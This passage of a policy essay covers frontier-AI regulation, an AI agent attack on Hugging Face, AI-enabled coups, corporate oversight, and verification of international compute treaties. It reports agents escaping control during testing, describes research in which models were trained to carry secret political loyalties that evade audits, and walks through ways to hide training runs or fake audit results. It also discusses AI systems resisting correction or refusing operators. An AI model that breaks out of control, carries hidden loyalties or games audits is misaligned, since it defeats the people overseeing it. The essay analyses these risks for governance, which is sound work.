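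These verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than it looks. Suppose a verifier accepts that a model will bring $10 trillion in benefits, and puts a 1 percent chance on a catastrophe costing $500 trillion. The expected loss is $5 trillion, so the model passes. A nuclear plant operator could not defend a 1 percent chance of disaster in this way.

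Like SB 53, the bill excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Neither would be much help against a president who used AI to seize power in ways that appeared lawful.

### Review before release

The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring government permission to release a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. Developers could generally release the model only if they followed the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

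The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would not cover whether a model would try to escape control, although the model's hacking ability is relevant to that risk. Because the review comes before release, it would also miss models that a company trains and uses only internally, like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

Current federal policy is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing.

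### What the new Congress may do

Neither bill had become law by December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July. In November the act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they have not passed before the new Congress meets in January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

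Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would have blocked states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

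Other proposals go further. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. MeriTalk also describes a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell to require independent audits before release.

Many of these bills will probably not pass. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Incident reporting and audits have the best chance, since both parties have supported them. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supports them.

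### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which rest on general laws that long predate frontier AI. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

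OpenAI has acknowledged in its own reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that staff had seen warning signs. Bonta also alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed his investigation. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

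OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

If Bonta wins, a court could impose conditions on OpenAI's internal testing, which no agency can do under SB 53. But he sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI had released a more capable model by then. Enforcement after the fact can still work for ordinary failures, because companies change their behaviour to avoid being sued.

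Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns, and after a successful AI takeover there might be no court to sue in. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk for $50 billion. Spending the money would prevent an expected loss to society of $1 trillion, but would save the company at most $10 billion in expected liability. A company that cared only about money would not spend it.

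### The case for and against mandatory review

That is the best argument for requiring review before a model is used. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. A rule that applies to every developer also removes an excuse for neglecting safety, since a careful company would no longer fall behind domestic rivals that skipped the review.

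The most practical objection is that governments lack the expertise. California has given itself until 2028 to decide who is qualified to verify an AI system. Even experienced evaluators depend on the companies they study. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. McNerney's office. A weak review could do harm if people took approval as evidence that a model was safe.

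Review periods also delay useful models, including some that would help defenders find security flaws. A developer that substantially changed its model every two months could always have one under review. Yet even 60 days may be too short to detect a model that hides its aims. A longer review is easier to justify for the few models that could plausibly escape control than for every new release.

Regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include some engineers from these companies. Large developers can also afford costs that would stop a smaller competitor. OpenAI's support for mandatory audits might reflect real concern, commercial advantage or both. Voluntary review doesn't avoid capture either, because the company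 chooses both the reviewer and the terms.

Under Gottheimer's bill, a model would be approved if the agency did not finish its review on time, so the industry would gain from keeping the agency understaffed. If a late review meant refusal instead, developers would have a reason to want a competent agency and to give it good evidence. But officials could then block a model indefinitely, including for political reasons, by not finishing the review.

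## What would stop the people who control AI from using it to seize power?

A government that can withhold a model from the public can also reserve it for its own use, as can the company that built it. The people in charge of either might then use the model to seize power, even if the model has no aims of its own. Testing the model reveals little about this danger, because the danger comes from the model's operators.

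The best-known account, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing power has always needed many people's cooperation. A coup leader needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders and a public that mostly goes along, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer have to persuade people to do it. Davidson and colleagues therefore think a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy.

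Armies still consist of people, so the danger of a coup leader replacing all soldiers with AI is some way off. But replacing some of them might be enough, because coups often succeed with a small part of the army while the rest waits to see who wins.

A human seizure of power also would not keep AI under human control for long. Someone who had replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to check what the AI was doing, which would make a later AI takeover easier.

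### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three risk factors. The most visible is AI loyal to the head of an institution. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey the president personally, and a chief executive could do the same with a company's staff. Nobody would have to hide this, because each replacement could look like an ordinary way to save money.

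Open loyalty is the easiest of these dangers to regulate, because legislatures would probably get some warning. Armies buy equipment slowly and from budgets that lawmakers approve. A law could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. But a leader could wait until the army depended on its AI systems and then change whose instructions they accept, so lawmakers would need to decide who controls the systems before the army bought them.

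A model's secret loyalty could give power to someone with no formal command. Senior staff at a frontier developer could train a model to secretly serve them, then sell it to an army that thinks the model will obey it. The model might also pass its loyalty on to later models it helps build.

A plot to make a frontier model secretly loyal to someone would probably be hard to keep secret today, because hundreds of people work on such a model. Secrecy gets easier as AI systems do more of the work and fewer people see each change. The plot would also be technically difficult, because a model useful for a coup would have to recognise when to act for the person it secretly served, even in circumstances nobody had foreseen. Researchers have so far built only much cruder versions of such a model.

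Even without a disloyal model, a few leaders could use exclusive access to seize power if their AI were far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. Competition limits this danger, because rivals three months behind a company will soon be able to do most of what it can. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI will speed up AI research, which could turn a short lead into a large one.

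Withholding a model for safety reasons can also give its developer exclusive access to it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it protected the public from an unreliable model, but the company was left with a model that its customers could not use.

### Why secret loyalties are hard to rule out

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small models to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise, they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of new conversations that met these conditions, and in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician.

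They then audited the models using five questioning methods that did not involve examining the models' internals. No method found the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, even when they already knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. Even with the politician's name, the best result for any method on these models was 17 percent. Without the name, an AI auditing agent also could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones.

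The models were small and each method used only ten prompts, so a better-funded audit might do better. A loyalty broad enough to help with a coup would have to affect many kinds of decisions, so it might also show up more often. But an auditor of a real model would not know whether it had a loyalty at all, let alone to whom.

The person who planted the loyalty may also have access to the audit. They could privately run it on many versions of the model and submit only one that passed, just as a developer could hire several evaluators and publish only the best report. Auditors therefore need some tests that nobody inside the company has seen.

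Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of the data, and it identified harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the total, though less precisely than when they were common. Sampling is less useful when harmful examples are much rarer. Earlier research they cite found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. If 250 such documents were scattered among 100 million, a random sample of 100,000 would have only a 22 percent chance of including even one.

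A monitor would therefore have to read all the data. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company had trained the model only on that data, and that the monitor did not have the same loyalty it was looking for.

### What the proposed safeguards could verify

Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules for how their models behave, including a rule against helping with coups. Anyone can then test a public model against its rules, but this does not show how a private model behaves. Anthropic says that Claude's constitution covers only its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a citizen who reads the constitution can't be sure what a version built for an army would refuse.

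Logs can show who asked a model to do what. They are most useful for the few activities that a coup would probably need, such as retraining a model, removing its safeguards or running huge numbers of copies. The logs have to be complete, and someone other than the company's leaders has to hold them. Even then, they only help people discover misuse afterwards, unless someone reads them as events happen.

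Requiring several people to approve these activities could prevent abuse instead of only recording it. The United States uses a similar rule for nuclear weapons, so that no single officer can launch a missile. Having several approvers adds little protection if the chief executive chooses all of them and can dismiss them, because they may all approve whatever the chief executive wants. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can neither choose nor dismiss. The computers should also block the model from running without the required approvals, because otherwise a leader could ignore the rule.

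Sharing access more widely is meant to keep a developer's leaders from having AI capabilities that no one else has. The developer could give a legislature, the courts and independent auditors the same models its leaders use, without publishing the weights. These outsiders could check that their models were as good as the leaders' by running difficult problems on both. An agreement on access would also have to cover computing power, because a leader running a million copies of a model could overwhelm a parliament running a thousand. Sharing also adds risk, since each new user might misuse the model or let someone steal it.

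Davidson and colleagues propose that governments let no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy from several suppliers. If an army bought a third of its AI systems from each of three companies, a loyalty planted by one company would affect only a third of them. Outsiders would struggle to verify any of this because military systems are secret. Legislators and judges with security clearances could inspect them, but only if the government allowed it, and a government planning to seize power would have good reason to refuse.

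### Who can overrule a company's leaders?

Most of these safeguards depend on someone inside the company who can say no to its chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have each created a body that might do this.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The existing trustees | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company |
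| What it can do | Elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors | Halt the release of a model it finds unsafe |
| What it cannot do | Dismiss the chief executive directly | Dismiss the chief executive |
| Known use of its power | It has appointed directors; no known removal | None confirmed |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They include Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined them in October 2026 and that the Trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk.

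The Trust would have to act through the board to restrain Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which says the Trust holds a special class of shares that gives it control over most board seats. The Trust could therefore replace directors who refused to dismiss him, but this would be slow, and the trustees would first have to learn that something was wrong.

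Anthropic's seven co-founders also jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee for nominations and governance.

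This structure protects the company's safety decisions from investors who want faster profits, but it gives much less protection against the founders, particularly if they agree with one another.

OpenAI's committee has more direct power. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person panel chaired by Kolter, a computer scientist. Sam Altman left the panel in 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company's board meetings. The other three members also sat on OpenAI's board when the agreements were announced, so they were overseeing a company they helped to run.

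Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement about GPT-6.1 Astra from OpenAI's head of safety systems. The quoted statement does not mention the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee played any part in the delay. The larger gap is that the committee is known for its power over releases, and leaders could use a model to seize power without releasing it.

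Formal powers may also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board lost because the company could not function without its employees. If AI systems did most of the work, employees would be less able to overturn a board's decision, but they would also be less able to resist a dangerous chief executive.

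### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company can also try to restrain a government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on how the US Department of Defense could use Claude. Amodei was concerned that the military could use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the department designated it a supply chain risk.

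The Pentagon based the designation on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation under one of them and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the appeals court's ruling a victory for the president and the Pentagon.

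*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes evidence of two incidents. At one agency, Claude had declined to answer questions that researchers put to it, and in the other case Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and two of the three judges found this fear reasonable. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The third judge thought that this law, like the other one, required malicious intent.

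The Pentagon has a fair argument about accountability. Voters elect the government but not Anthropic's managers, and a company that decides which operations an army may carry out has a kind of power over the state. A supplier that can train a model to refuse could also, in principle, train it to be loyal to the supplier.

But Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. A secret loyalty is dangerous because the buyer does not know about it. Anthropic also argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. And "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit on a government that can change the law or interpret it broadly.

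Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among Anthropic's supporters, while Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) describes a Trump-aligned group that supports the Pentagon. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

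For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to supply the Pentagon, with limits it said were similar to Anthropic's. A company can withhold its own model, but a state can avoid that company's limits unless every capable supplier insists on them or a law imposes them.

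### Should an AI ever refuse its operator?

The safety argument for the obedient model that the Pentagon wanted is that it would not take over on its own. However, it would help an operator who wanted to seize power. A system that resists orders it considers wrong might prevent that, but people would then have to rely on its judgement. A misaligned system could resist correction in the same way, claiming that its operators were behaving illegitimately.

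| How the AI behaves | Protection against AI takeover | Protection against human power seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Strong, if it really does always obey | None |
| Refuses and resists control when it judges its operator illegitimate | Depends on its aims and judgement | Strong, if its aims and judgement are good |
| Refuses, but accepts shutdown and retraining | Fairly strong | Lasts until someone retrains or replaces it |

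Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen versions of the last approach. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic makes much the same argument as Davidson and colleagues. It notes that power grabs have needed many people's help, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the order comes from Anthropic. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must always refuse to help with the most extreme and illegitimate seizures of power.

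The constitution also limits what Claude may do after refusing. If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but it should not lie, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission.

OpenAI relies more on rules and less on the model's own judgement. The late 2025 version of its Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from companies that build on the model, then those from users. Under the spec, the model should not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, or take it upon itself to enforce law or morality. OpenAI also commits to never letting its models be used for mass surveillance or to undermine participation in civic life.

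The difference matters most when the danger comes from the developer. Anthropic explicitly tells Claude to refuse to help seize power even if Anthropic asks, whereas OpenAI writes the rules at the top of its model's chain of command and can rewrite them. But Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's judgment. In a constitutional crisis, both sides would claim to be defending the legitimate government, and a model that sees only part of the situation could refuse the wrong side. OpenAI's rules are more predictable, and outsiders can more easily test whether a model follows them.

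Under both approaches, a leader who controls training can retrain the model to stop refusing. Developers also keep versions of their models with fewer safeguards for testing, as OpenAI did for the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A leader with access to such a version might find that it doesn't refuse. Refusals therefore protect people from a model's developer only if retraining the model, or using a version with fewer safeguards, requires the consent of people the leader cannot replace.

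## Could rival states verify each other's commitments?

A country's leaders cannot dismiss a foreign government, so a treaty might restrain them where domestic checks fail. A treaty could also support the claim that nobody else will build a system that takes over, which no developer can make alone. But neither the United States nor China is likely to limit its own AI just because the other promises to do the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether such agreements are politically possible can depend on whether states can verify them.

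### Which promises leave traces

States could promise to limit the size of training runs, stop certain kinds of research, or keep models out of wide use until they have safeguards. Large training runs are the easiest to observe, because they need thousands of specialised chips, data centres to hold them and a lot of electricity. Research leaves much less evidence, since a better algorithm may start as an idea that one person tests on a few chips. Wide use of a model also takes many chips, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether the model's safeguards are on or off. Foreign testers could question a public chatbot, but they would learn nothing about secret uses, and the developer might recognise them and give them a safer model.

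*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) centres verification on advanced AI chips because they are expensive and come from very few factories. Electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to rely on it, and algorithms and data take up so little space that anyone can hide them. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. This limit keeps inspectors away from ordinary computers, but it leaves out small projects that might still be dangerous.

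### Hiding a training run

The length of a training run depends on how many operations (additions and multiplications) it takes, and on the number and speed of the chips:

time = operations / (chips × operations per second per chip).

Take a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages roughly that speed in practice. The run takes

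10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. A foreign government could probably find such a site from its grid connection or from satellite images, including infrared ones that show its heat.

A patient violator could use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 chips would finish the same run in a year on 11 megawatts, no more than some factories use. If they were spread over ten sites, each site would draw about 1.1 megawatts. Splitting a run makes it less efficient because the chips have to exchange results over long distances, but developers are getting better at it, according to Baker and colleagues. They treat satellite images as a useful supplement that a determined state could evade.

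Better algorithms make hiding easier every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. After *n* years, a developer can match today's 10^26 run with

10^26 / 3^n operations.

In a little over four years, the number of operations needed would fall to 10^24. A thousand chips could do that many in 29 days, and about 80 chips, which would fit in a small room, could do them in a year. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

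### Counting the chips

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, companies would declare in confidence which large groups of chips they own and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the records are true, that the recorded work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that no data centre is hidden. A violator will exploit the weakest check, so catching 95 percent of false records is of little use if 70 percent of hidden data centres escape notice.

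A chip registry addresses the problem of hidden data centres. It would record every AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would visit a random sample. Suppose a country has registered 4 million chips, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped worldwide in 2023, and has secretly moved 8,000 of them, or 0.2 percent. By the rule of three, inspectors who ask to see 1,500 randomly chosen chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had moved only 80 chips, inspectors would need to ask for about 150,000 to have the same chance.

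These odds assume that the country cannot substitute another chip before the inspectors arrive, so each chip needs an identity that is hard to fake. They also cover only chips in the registry, but owners have already bought millions of chips, and smugglers have no reason to register theirs. Scher and colleagues argue that older chips will still matter as new ones are added, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would trace older chips through sales records, power use, informants and short-notice inspections.

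### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. One option is to have the chips record this themselves. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Under a stricter design, the chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence.

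The suspected violator owns the chip and can attack its security features in private. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security chips in 2020. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust security features designed by an American company. If the features proved faulty, replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

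Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. Network taps would record a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors could compare it with what the declared work should produce. Power meters and other sensors would estimate how much computing took place. But if the estimate for a 100,000-chip data centre can be wrong by 5 percent, the owner could use 5,000 chips for undeclared work. Over a year, those chips would perform about 6 × 10^25 operations, well over half of the run calculated above, and the owner would not need a hidden building.

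Another method is to repeat some of the declared work. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, a developer keeps snapshots of a model's weights from different points in training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors pick random segments between snapshots, rerun each one from its starting snapshot and check that the result is close to the next snapshot. If a run has 10,000 segments and inspectors repeat 300 without finding a problem, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the segments are false. For a run of 10^26 operations, repeating those 300 segments takes 3 percent of the original computing, or about 87 days on 1,000 chips.

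The developer might fabricate records that pass the test without doing the training, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch this. Re-running also checks only the work the developer has declared, so it would not reveal a second, secret run.

People may notice violations that instruments miss. OpenAI named 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a violation, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one would do so. For a team of 20, the chance would be about 18 percent. States could protect and reward whistleblowers, let inspectors interview staff, and use their own spies. These methods become less effective as AI systems take over the work and fewer people need to know about it.

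| Method | Readiness | Main cost | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and inspections | Feasible for new chips; older ones need tracing | Inspectors, cameras and records | Smuggled or older chips never enter the registry |
| Features inside chips | Early versions exist, but experts expect attackers to break them | Possibly replacing millions of chips | The owner defeats the chip's security |
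| Network taps | Still a research problem | Up to millions of devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version | The taps miss some traffic or cannot decrypt it |
| Power meters and other sensors | Simple sensors, but unsolved problems in interpreting them | Up to one sensor per chip | Undeclared work fits within the margin of error |
| Re-running samples | Tested only in research | Separate computers that both sides trust | Fabricated records pass |
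| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soon | Low | A small, loyal team keeps the secret |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Mostly existing budgets | Other countries cannot check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. In practice, the layers would be only partly independent, because taps, meters and repeated samples all work only at sites that inspectors know about. One hidden data centre full of unregistered chips would evade them all, leaving only people and intelligence services to find it.

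### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

Inspection could give a rival the weights and algorithms that an agreement was meant to control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would demonstrate compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

Rival states could verify each other's commitments by building a small computing centre that both countries guard. The inspecting country supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the result. The inspected country controls everything that leaves the building, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". Another option is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that runs an agreed test on encrypted data from both sides. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, though those partners were not trying to cheat each other. *AI Verification*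 (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools like these could make AI agreements credible without exposing secrets.

Revealing so little makes a "fail" result hard to resolve. The inspectors will want to know the reason, and the inspected country may claim that the result is wrong. Human auditors could investigate, but they would learn more with each question. AI auditors might be a better compromise because their memory can be erased afterwards, but both countries would first have to agree on an AI they trusted.

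The secrecy objection therefore seems strongest against inspecting what happens inside a training run, and weaker against a registry. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and the location of a data centre is probably no more sensitive.

### What nuclear inspectors find and miss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site, take samples, and leave seals and cameras that reveal tampering. They also check the design of plants under construction for hidden rooms and pipes. The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

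International Atomic Energy Agency inspections work best on material that a country has declared. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, part of it at a site they visited regularly. They also discovered the reactor that Syria was building only after Israel bombed it in 2007. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

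Detection also didn't stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. The IAEA reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. Two of those members are the United States and China, the countries whose promises on AI matter most.

AI is harder to inspect than uranium in several ways:

- Nobody can copy uranium, but anyone with access can copy a model's weights, so finding every chip would not mean finding every model.
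- Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.
- The amount of uranium in a bomb changes slowly, while the computing needed for a given capability falls quickly.
- The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of material ready for a weapon within about a month. A run on 100,000 chips could finish in that time, and the country would keep the model.

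Chips are like enrichment equipment in that few companies can make them. A registry that tracked chips from the factory onward would take advantage of this, as controls on nuclear suppliers do.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written a full draft agreement that shows what a prohibition on superintelligence might require. The United States and China would lead a coalition and initially form its executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models.

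These limits are far below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it in the same way. Outside monitored sites, no one could keep more computing power together than that of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed used above, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24.

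The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Without such a ban, better algorithms would steadily undermine the limit on computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do this research. Inspectors would interview them and check that approved training used only known methods. The research ban is the weakest part of the draft because a country could hide a few dozen of its best researchers from inspectors, and their results might leave no trace until somebody used them.

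All major countries would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A country could also withdraw. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that quit could begin a large run immediately, and the others might have only weeks to respond. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then try to disrupt the project by other means, which could be extremely dangerous against a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling chips and factories could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the chips so that people would still benefit from existing AI.

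They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, so they suggest starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. Governments could act sooner on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls on them to support the development of tools that would let people deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* repeats the request and argues that such tools would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other. A government could pay for this work without accepting the case for a ban, because the same tools could verify safety tests or a much higher limit on training.

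### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

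US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says that a week after Bessent's speech, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

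Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media, which quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on guardrails, which would mean little until the governments specified them.

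The military promise would be almost impossible to verify. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Even an accurate record of approvals would not show whether the officer had time to think.

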